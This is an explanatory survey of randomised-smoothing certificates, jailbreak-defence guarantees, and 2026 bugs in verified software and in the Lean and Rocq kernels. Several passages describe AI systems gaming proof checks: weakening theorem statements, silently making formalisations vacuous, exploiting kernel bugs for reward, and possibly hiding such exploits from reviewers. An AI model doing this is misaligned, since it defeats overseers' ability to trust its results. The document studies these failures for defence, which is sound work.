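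The repaired procedure takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image if it reuses the same noise for all images, up from 9.82 before the repair, and 31.70 seconds if it draws fresh noise for each. Reusing the noise is valid, but one unlucky set of samples can then make many certificates wrong at once. Certified accuracy hardly changed for ordinary networks, falling from 60.2% to 60.0% at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, so an honest producer loses almost nothing by adopting the repair.

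### Discarded votes

Variants of smoothing can also give invalid certificates in exact arithmetic. AuditVotes discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure and takes the majority vote of the rest. Its released code used the winning class's share of the remaining votes as p. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the theorem applies instead to the winning class's share of all copies, because the fraction discarded can change as the input moves. If the system discards nine copies out of ten and 90% of the rest agree, that share is only 9%.

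The released formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.07% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. When Khilji and colleagues counted the discarded copies in the total, it fell to 32.02%, below the 39.17% for the same network without a filter. They also searched for actual failures around 128 images and, for 12 of them, used fresh samples to confirm that the label changed inside the reported radius.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

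*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still described smoothing as the certification method that seems to scale best to large datasets and models. Most of the recent progress comes from denoising. A diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, first removes much of the noise, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The theorem covers this combination because f can be any program.

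| ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | not listed | 19% |
| Denoising, 2025, one noise level | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0% |
| Noise chosen for each image, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The second row is from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). Its accuracy drops to zero at radius 2.0 because that is above the largest radius that can be certified, which is proportional to σ.

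Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) try to avoid this trade-off in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (third row) by using a second network to choose σ for each image. An attacker could try to change that choice, so they smooth this network as well and report the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate may fail with probability 0.05%, which keeps the total at 0.1%. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, their system loses about four percentage points at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and gains 17 at radius 2.0. They formalised their proofs in Lean, which protects against errors like the one in AuditVotes but not against faulty sampling.

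Their ImageNet system has 857 million parameters in its denoiser and classifier, about six times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The competition's verifiers offer a different kind of guarantee, however, because they are meant to prove properties of the network itself, without a chance of sampling error.

Other methods reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most certificates with a substitute that takes less computation. It limits how often it wrongly approves an input on average, but doesn't guarantee the result for any particular input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the input, so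 these figures are not comparable with those in the table. It also calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation to the network, so the resulting radius is an estimate rather than a certificate unless the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

### Language models

Smoothing carries over to language models most directly when their input includes numbers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that answer questions about images, but only against changes to the image, not the text. It also studies how the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples, since running such a model tens of thousands of times per input is impractical. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical measurements of network traffic. It uses 200 samples, which limits the radius to about 0.45 at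 σ = 0.25.

Randomised smoothing is harder to apply to text, because adding 0.3 to a word has no meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that certification for language models therefore needs a different formulation. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it would normally refuse to. An early defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general theoretical analysis of such defences and a method that also works on closed models.

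*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states SmoothLLM's guarantee formally. If each altered copy independently has a probability a of not producing a jailbreak, then the defence works with N copies with probability

Σ (N choose t) aᵗ(1 − a)^(N−t), summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and a = 0.8, this is 99.4%. But a is derived from an assumption that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure measures p with a confidence bound. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds in practice. For the two kinds of attack it examined, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a curve fitted to measured success rates, which makes the guarantee more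 realistic for those attacks. A new attack may not follow the same curve, whereas an image certificate covers every change within the radius, including ones nobody has tried.

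## Proved software and the bugs still found in it

A proof about an ordinary program can cover every input, with no need to sample or to guess how attackers behave. People still find bugs in programs whose proofs are valid. The specification may omit or misstate something, the bug may be in a component that has no proof, or a layer beneath the program, such as the compiler or the processor, may not work as the proof assumes.

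### Specifying a sorting routine

The sorting routine that always returns an empty list, mentioned earlier, meets a specification that requires only that the output be in order. For an output list of length n, that specification is

for every i, if 0 ≤ i < n − 1, then out[i] ≤ out[i + 1].

A sorting routine can be proved to return a list in which no entry is larger than the next and still be wrong, because an empty list satisfies this rule. If the output must also be as long as the input, the routine can still return all zeros. If the same numbers must also occur in both lists, it can still turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3. The specification must require every number to occur equally often in the input and the output. For a list of whole numbers, this condition and the ordering rule together allow only one output, but they don't limit how long the routine takes.

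A program that searches for proofs may find shortcuts that few programmers would take on purpose, such as returning an empty list. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug.

### lean-zip

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that lean-zip successfully decompresses its own compressed output to the original bytes, at any compression level, for any input smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). Lean's developers later presented a version in which the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

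The round-trip theorem alone does not show that lean-zip compresses anything, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip does have other proofs about its compression method. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send any bytes.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't assume the code was bug-free and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect illegal memory accesses, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory faults in the code generated from lean-zip's Lean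 source, but it found two other bugs.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header lists the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header falsely lists a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program, causing a denial of service.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime asks for n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. A 64-bit processor computes this sum modulo 2^64. If the header claims a size of 2^64 − 1, then

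(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The Lean 4 runtime has a heap overflow in every version up to April 2026. It reserves 23 bytes, then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into that space and overwrites the memory beyond it.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Its limit of one gibibyte applies to the data being compressed, not to the number in an archive's header, and neither of its two functions reads archives. The archive reader had no theorems. A proof that it never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have ruled out the denial of service and blocked this route to the overflow. But no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the overflow itself, because in Lean's logic a byte array is a mathematical object that takes up no memory, and the proofs assume that the runtime implements it faithfully.

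The clean result for the Lean code is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the value of the round-trip proof. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without theorems, and the experiment had no unproved Lean program for comparison.

### CompCert and seL4

Older proved programs had bugs in similar places. CompCert is an optimising C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study that tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. If the same source gives different results when compiled with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 new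 bugs in various compilers.

CompCert did much better than the others, but Csmith did find bugs in it. One involved the expression

−1 <= (1 && x).

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and should return 1. CompCert compared the numbers as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, and returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which translated the source code before the proved part of the compiler ran. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

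Another problem was in the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the 16-bit offset field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The formal model of the processor lacked this limit. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 they could no longer find wrong output from its development version.

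seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core, of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification says for every input. They also listed what the proof assumed to be correct: the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the system, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Later work compared the compiled ARM program with the C code, so that users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler.

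Testers can use such a list to decide where to look for bugs and to see which attacks the proof cannot exclude. The specification describes what the kernel computes but not how long it takes, so it doesn't cover attacks like Spectre, which infer secrets from a processor's timing.

### The libcrux dispute

In 2026, the companies Cryspen and Symbolic Software disagreed publicly about how clearly such limits had been explained for libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Cryspen develops libcrux and had proved parts of it in F*, a language for writing and verifying programs. In February, Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. For instance, a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs could wrap around to zero, causing the library to reuse numbers that must be unique for each message. An attacker could then forge or read messages.

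In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied that not all of libcrux was verified and that the bugs found so far were in unverified code. One was in fallback code for processors without a certain instruction, and another was in a hand-written wrapper. Bhargavan reported the same pattern in HACL*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. HACL* consists of 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified F* code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified C.

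Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", responded by reporting two errors in the specification and one false lemma. All three concern ML-KEM, a standard method, meant to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key.

ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, it multiplies by 3,329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. In integer arithmetic, one rounds a division by adding half the divisor first:

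correct: (3,329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

libcrux's specification: (3,329x + 1,664) / 2^d, rounded down.

The number 1,664 is correct for the shortening step, which divides by 3,329, and someone had used it for both. With d = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0, and 1 to 2,496 instead of 1,665. (Symbolic Software overstates the error a little in claiming that the formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists. With d = 11, both expand 0 to 0.)

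The other specification error leaves out an encryption step that converts a polynomial from one representation to another before adding it to others. In both cases the Rust code is right, so no valid proof that it matches the specification could exist. Trying to check such a proof would have exposed the mistakes, but the build settings made F* *admit* the relevant module, which means accepting its claims without proof.

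The false lemma states that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit in one bit. It was in a module that the build by default accepted without checking, because checking it was slow. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that the project re-verifies all code before accepting any change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that turned on checking for slow modules.

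Bhargavan's statement is true in the narrow sense that none of these three errors made the running code compute a wrong result. The status table is harder to defend, since a proof that the checker skips gives users no more assurance than a comment in the code. Symbolic Software also objects that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. It further objects that Bhargavan's reply left out four of six vulnerabilities, including the two most dangerous. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the developers and be patient while they investigate.

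*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the case, counts 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine are in unverified code and four are in specifications and proofs, so the two sides largely agree about where most bugs occur. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi also found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

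### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. They already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library. The project turned what these tests check into theorems.

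EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

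According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, provided that the kernel is sound (researchers found bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026). The consumer does have to trust the theorem statements and the assumptions behind them. These describe a program that

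- runs on a model of a RISC-V processor that behaves as specified,
- runs in a single thread,
- contains all its library code in one file instead of loading some of it at run time,
- has a fixed amount of memory, and
- gets the responses from Linux that the model predicts.

The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they apply only to that machine code. Most laptops and phones have x86 or ARM processors, and compiling the same library for them produces different machine code. A proof for those processors needs a model of their instructions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program and notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

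Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat. If a library needed a fix, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users don't benefit until they update.

If a test asserts only that a library never crashes, a library that rejects every input or returns wrong answers can still satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To exclude these bugs, someone has to write the rules down, which the project did in a few cases. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format.

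### Checking a specification

AI can also write specifications, but so far less reliably than it writes proofs. Tolmach and Klaus collect several measurements of this. An agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, and 89.5% of the translations compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another benchmark, models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. When one team asked Claude to describe a particular implementation of Raft, a method for keeping several computers' records consistent, it essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with the implementation.

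One example from the study shows how a false claim can become provable. A system had to formalise the incorrect step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45), and it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem is valid but useless. Every specially trained system in the study made changes of this kind without flagging them, and the systems that were best at formalising correct statements made them most often. Asking for one value of x that satisfies the assumption would expose the problem.

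Having a second model review the specifications helps only partly. In one study, AI-written specifications for Rust programs accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some correct ones, and the AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

A proof assistant helps human reviewers mainly by reducing how much they have to read. *Why Lean?* (2026) cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a Lean development needs no human review if one trusts Lean's checker and its mathematical library. The rest can still take a long time. When Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* formalised a cryptographic paper, the main bottleneck for the humans was the definitions and theorem statements, and they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until an auditor could read them line by line.

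Reviewers can also run a specification if it is executable. If anyone had evaluated libcrux's formula at d = 1 and x = 0, the result of 832 would have revealed the error. For a larger system, reviewers can generate inputs automatically and compare the specification's results with those of the real program. In the Anthropic and Theorem project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. Such a comparison can miss errors that random programs rarely trigger, but it tests the specification against something other than its author's understanding.

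Testing a specification with deliberately wrong programs is also useful. If the empty-list routine passes, the specification needs another condition. These tests take little effort, but they catch only the mistakes that someone thinks to try.

Reviewing one specification and reusing it many times also saves effort. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translating Rocq code into Lean. People define once how to generate the specification for any translation task, and the system applies that definition to each new piece of code. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. The method suits translation because the original code determines what the result should mean. A new program has no such original. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for a user interface.

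Keles also wants people to name the properties they proved, and the object they proved them about, instead of calling software "formally verified". The case of SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, supports this advice. In October 2025, its developers announced that they had formally verified all its core "chips", the components that represent processor instructions. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties for only certain parts of the system.

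## The 2026 bugs in the Lean and Rocq proof checkers

The proofs about lean-zip and the 123 open-source libraries are only as reliable as Lean and Rocq, the proof assistants that checked them. In 2026, people using AI models found several ways to make both systems accept false theorems.

### Proof search and the kernel

People rarely write out a Lean proof in full. They write short commands called tactics, or have a language model write them. A large program called the elaborator then turns these into a *proof term*, a complete proof in Lean's logical language. The tactics and the elaborator may contain mistakes, because the much smaller kernel checks the proof term afterwards. As in proof-carrying code, checking a proof means type-checking an expression. A proof of "A and B implies B and A", for example, is a function that takes a proof h of "A and B" and returns its two parts in the opposite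 order:

```
fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The expressions h.1 and h.2, called projections, extract the first and second parts of h. If a faulty tactic produced ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would determine that this proves "A and B", not "B and A", and reject it.

Lean can store and export proof terms, which serve as certificates that a sceptic can check with a different program. A proof assistant that allows this satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath system in the 1960s.

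LCF, a system that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, has a data type called "theorem". The programming language ensures that only a few trusted functions, one for each rule of inference, can create a value of this type. One of them takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code may call these functions in any order. The system doesn't need to record the steps, which saves memory, but someone who doubts a theorem has no proof to inspect and has to rerun the program that produced it. Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4 follow the LCF design, while Lean and Rocq construct proof terms.

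### The false Collatz disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof checker Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It did not use `sorry`, the keyword that lets an author skip a proof. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

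On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, a proposition from which every other statement follows. The repository therefore contained no information about the Collatz conjecture. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

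The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to construct its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which in this example represents lists of trees.

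A type can have a "phantom" parameter, which none of its constructors mention. These parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never type-checked the expressions supplied for them. An author could supply an ill-typed expression and get the kernel to accept a proof of False. Lean's elaborator does check these expressions, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

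Nanoda checked the position correctly but had a separate bug. A projection such as h.1 also records the name of h's type, and nanoda did not verify this name. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. In Kumar's file, Lean never inspected one expression, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted it, so the file got past both checkers.

An attacker can get a bad proof past two checkers by finding one bug in each and writing a file that triggers both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Lean bug, by its nature, made such combinations possible. If each checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, at random and independently, both would accept only one in a million, but this calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

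Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced together by coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation: models capable of finding the Lean bug had recently become available.

### Other bugs in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026, a researcher using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, so Lean wasn't the only proof checker with such bugs. The Collatz bug was one of several that summer.

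| Lean fix released | Bug | Found by | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A flaw that a program running in the kernel's own process could exploit | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unchecked phantom parameters | Kumar, with AI | Had a different bug, already fixed |
| 10 August | Several programming mistakes | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a cybersecurity model | Caught them all |
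| 21 August | Inconsistent equality tests | Selsam, with internal OpenAI models | Caught both exploits |
| 21 August | A faulty test for propositions | Selsam, with internal OpenAI models | Accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | An overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | Selsam, with internal OpenAI models | Not affected |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains the three August bugs that Selsam found with the internal models. The first concerned the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its successful comparisons and linked them, so that if it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it also treated a and c as equal. The answer for a and c could then depend on which comparisons came first, and a carefully written file could turn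 this inconsistency into a proof of False.

The second bug is more worrying for anyone who relies on independent checkers, because it shows that separately written checkers can share mistakes. When the kernel tested whether certain malformed expressions were propositions, it returned "no" instead of rejecting them, and then skipped a safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, so an attacker could fool both checkers with this one bug. Lean4Lean, a checker that its developers are trying to prove correct, probably lacked this bug. But it had the Collatz bug, because its developers had copied its handling of inductive types from the official kernel.

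The third bug was in Lean's runtime, as was the overflow that fuzzing found through lean-zip. The runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter. Forcing the counter past its limit could make the runtime free memory that was still in use, and an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of available memory could use this to prove False.

All three bugs required deliberately constructed input (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). They therefore give little reason to doubt proofs that mathematicians wrote in good faith, but they matter a great deal to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers.

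### More kernels or smaller ones

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs and a current version of nanoda would have caught it. Some people had proposed restricting which programs can send definitions to the kernel. He called this "misguided" because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. He regards this separation as one of the main advantages of proof terms.

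Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, drew a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. Supporters of proof terms argue that independent programs can check them. Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed, and in the Collatz case the independent checker failed too. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case your own breaks down.

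Paulson also objects that systems with proof terms put too much in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and in Rocq several soundness bugs came from built-in pattern matching on recursive functions. In set theory and simple type theory, developers can construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few principles and prove that the constructions work. A mistake in a construction then makes a proof fail instead of making a false theorem provable. Paulson admits that this work is "like breaking rocks" and that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

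His claim about independent checkers soon became outdated, because nanoda caught the programming mistakes that Selsam's first search had found in the official kernel. But those mistakes turned up in deliberate bug hunts, and nanoda missed the faulty test for propositions. The evidence on kernel size favours Paulson, since both the Collatz bug and several of the August fixes involved inductive types. The Lean developers have moved some way towards his position. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler definitions and caught both exploits of the equality tests.

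The LCF design has a drawback when the producer may be hostile, because an LCF system normally runs the producer's proof script in the same process as the trusted functions. The programming language then has to protect those functions from malicious code. A proof term, by contrast, is plain data that a checker can read without running the producer's code.

Lean's developers have also encouraged people to write more checkers. Their Lean Kernel Arena tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 there were 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The official kernel judged every proof correctly. Nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs but declined to judge two valid ones. Lean4Lean also rejected all the invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones too, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. A Fortran checker accepted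 six invalid proofs. The tests include the Collatz exploit and other known problems, so a perfect score is better evidence against old bugs than against new ones.

### Lean's ladder of checks

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It then describes four checks, each protecting against more than the one before.

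| Check | What it adds | What the consumer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The statement, the imported libraries and all axioms |
| List of axioms | Reveals skipped proofs and extra axioms, even in imported files | The statement and the honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Rechecks stored proofs and catches theorems that a program added without a check | The statement, the format of the stored files and the absence of a determined attacker |
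| comparator | Isolates the producer's code and confirms that the theorem matches the consumer's statement | The statement, Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and its sandbox |

A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the blue marks are not enough. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company used GPT-5.6 and found a mismatch between a text-processing function's definition in Lean's logic and its compiled version. For certain extreme inputs, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean lets authors settle some steps by running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that prove Fermat's theorem. The editor displayed blue marks, but the list of axioms included an extra one saying that the compiled code's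 answer was correct. This was not a kernel bug, because the proof's author had explicitly added the compiler to the trusted base.

With comparator, the consumer writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the producer's proof in a sandbox, which limits what the producer's code can do. It then exports the proof term, checks it with the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the consumer's statement. As in proof-carrying code, the consumer decides what must be proved and takes only the proof from the producer.

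In July 2026, comparator used only the official kernel by default, so it did not catch the Collatz bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a second bug with the same effect, which Selsam's search had found. The online version of comparator now runs nanoda as well. In October, Lean gained a command that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that the command's `--paranoid` option runs four additional kernels, two of which have machine-checked correctness proofs. The option also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop rather than give a wrong answer if its memory becomes corrupted.

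Even if every kernel works perfectly, the consumer still relies on Lean's logic being consistent. Earlier work had shown that it is consistent if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of them. Most mathematicians who accept the extended set theory therefore have little reason to worry about Lean's logic, and whether the theorem is stated correctly is a more practical concern.

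### A valid proof of a different theorem

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates the second question with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but it is false, so nobody can prove it without exploiting a bug.

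A misstatement is more dangerous when it is easy to prove. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number n from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes p and q. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately replaced the equation p + q = n with a condition that amounts to (p + q) − n = 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for n = 20, because 6 − 20 = 0, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in the online comparator correctly accepted the proof, because it is a valid proof of the altered statement. Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the wrong sum for all but one.

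An expert would probably spot either mistake in a short statement, but some statements are long. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. As the Goldbach example shows, though, a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove.

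In other cases the statement is correct but readers assume it covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with such code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

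A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written proof. When an AI system translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can repair or replace steps until Lean accepts the result. The Lean theorem still holds, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

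### Rewards and very large proofs

AI companies can use Lean to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success and makes it more likely to repeat what it did. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, a proof that exploits a bug receives the same reward as a valid one. A proof of False would be especially useful to the model, because the same exploit would let it prove any theorem. A model that discovered such an exploit during training could learn to use it routinely. If reviewers also inspected its proofs, training might reward the model for hiding the exploit.

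So far the evidence is about what models can do when asked. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for the inconsistent equality tests. But in *Riemann con leche* (3 December 2026), Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being told to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. A trainer can reduce the risk by requiring several kernels to agree before giving a reward. This can be quick, since con-leche, one of the kernels with a correctness proof, can check Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Requiring agreement doesn't help if the model also writes the theorem statement and can make it easier to prove.

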